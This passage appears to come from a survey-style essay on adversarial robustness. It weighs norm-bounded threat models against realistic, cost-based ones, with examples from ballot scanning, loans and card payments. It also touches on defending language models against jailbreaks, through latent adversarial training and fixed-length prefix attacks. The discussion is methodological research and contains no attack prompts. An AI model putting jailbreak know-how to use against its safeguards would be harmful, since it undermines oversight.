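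Some defences apply a norm bound to a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations, typically within an L2 limit, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. This avoids a search through possible prompts. As with bounds on inputs, however, the limit may allow internal states that no prompt can produce and exclude states that a real jailbreak does produce. Rando and colleagues count this method among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can quantify formally.

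### What realistic threat models give up

Realistic threat models lack the comparability that supporters of norm bounds value. The ballot limits apply to small greyscale bubbles and the loan prices to one set of application forms, so neither helps to compare defences for other uses. The limits and prices are also easy to dispute. Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a system that withstands attacks when they are cheap also withstands them when they cost more. But a cautious defence can reduce accuracy. Training on the card payments against an attacker with a $30 budget reduced it so much that ignoring the columns the attacker could change worked better.

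Vagueness is a problem mainly for threat models that rely on human judgement, since a budget is as exact as a norm bound once someone has fixed the prices. Terms such as "content-preserving" and "non-suspicious" are vague, and Gilmer and colleagues admit that no obvious function can test for them. They suggest training a model on some families of harmless transformations and testing it on others, which is repeatable but doesn't cover everything an attacker might try. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*, a short commentary on their paper, speculates that norm-bounded attacks are popular partly because one short equation defines them and they require no knowledge of the application.

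How much this matters depends on the purpose of the research. Rando and colleagues distinguish work on real security problems from work aimed at scientific understanding, and want each paper to say which it is. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues likewise treat robustness as a measure of how far machines still are from human perception, which requires no realistic attacker. Language-model research could use similar problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but Rando and colleagues observe that the field has largely avoided them.
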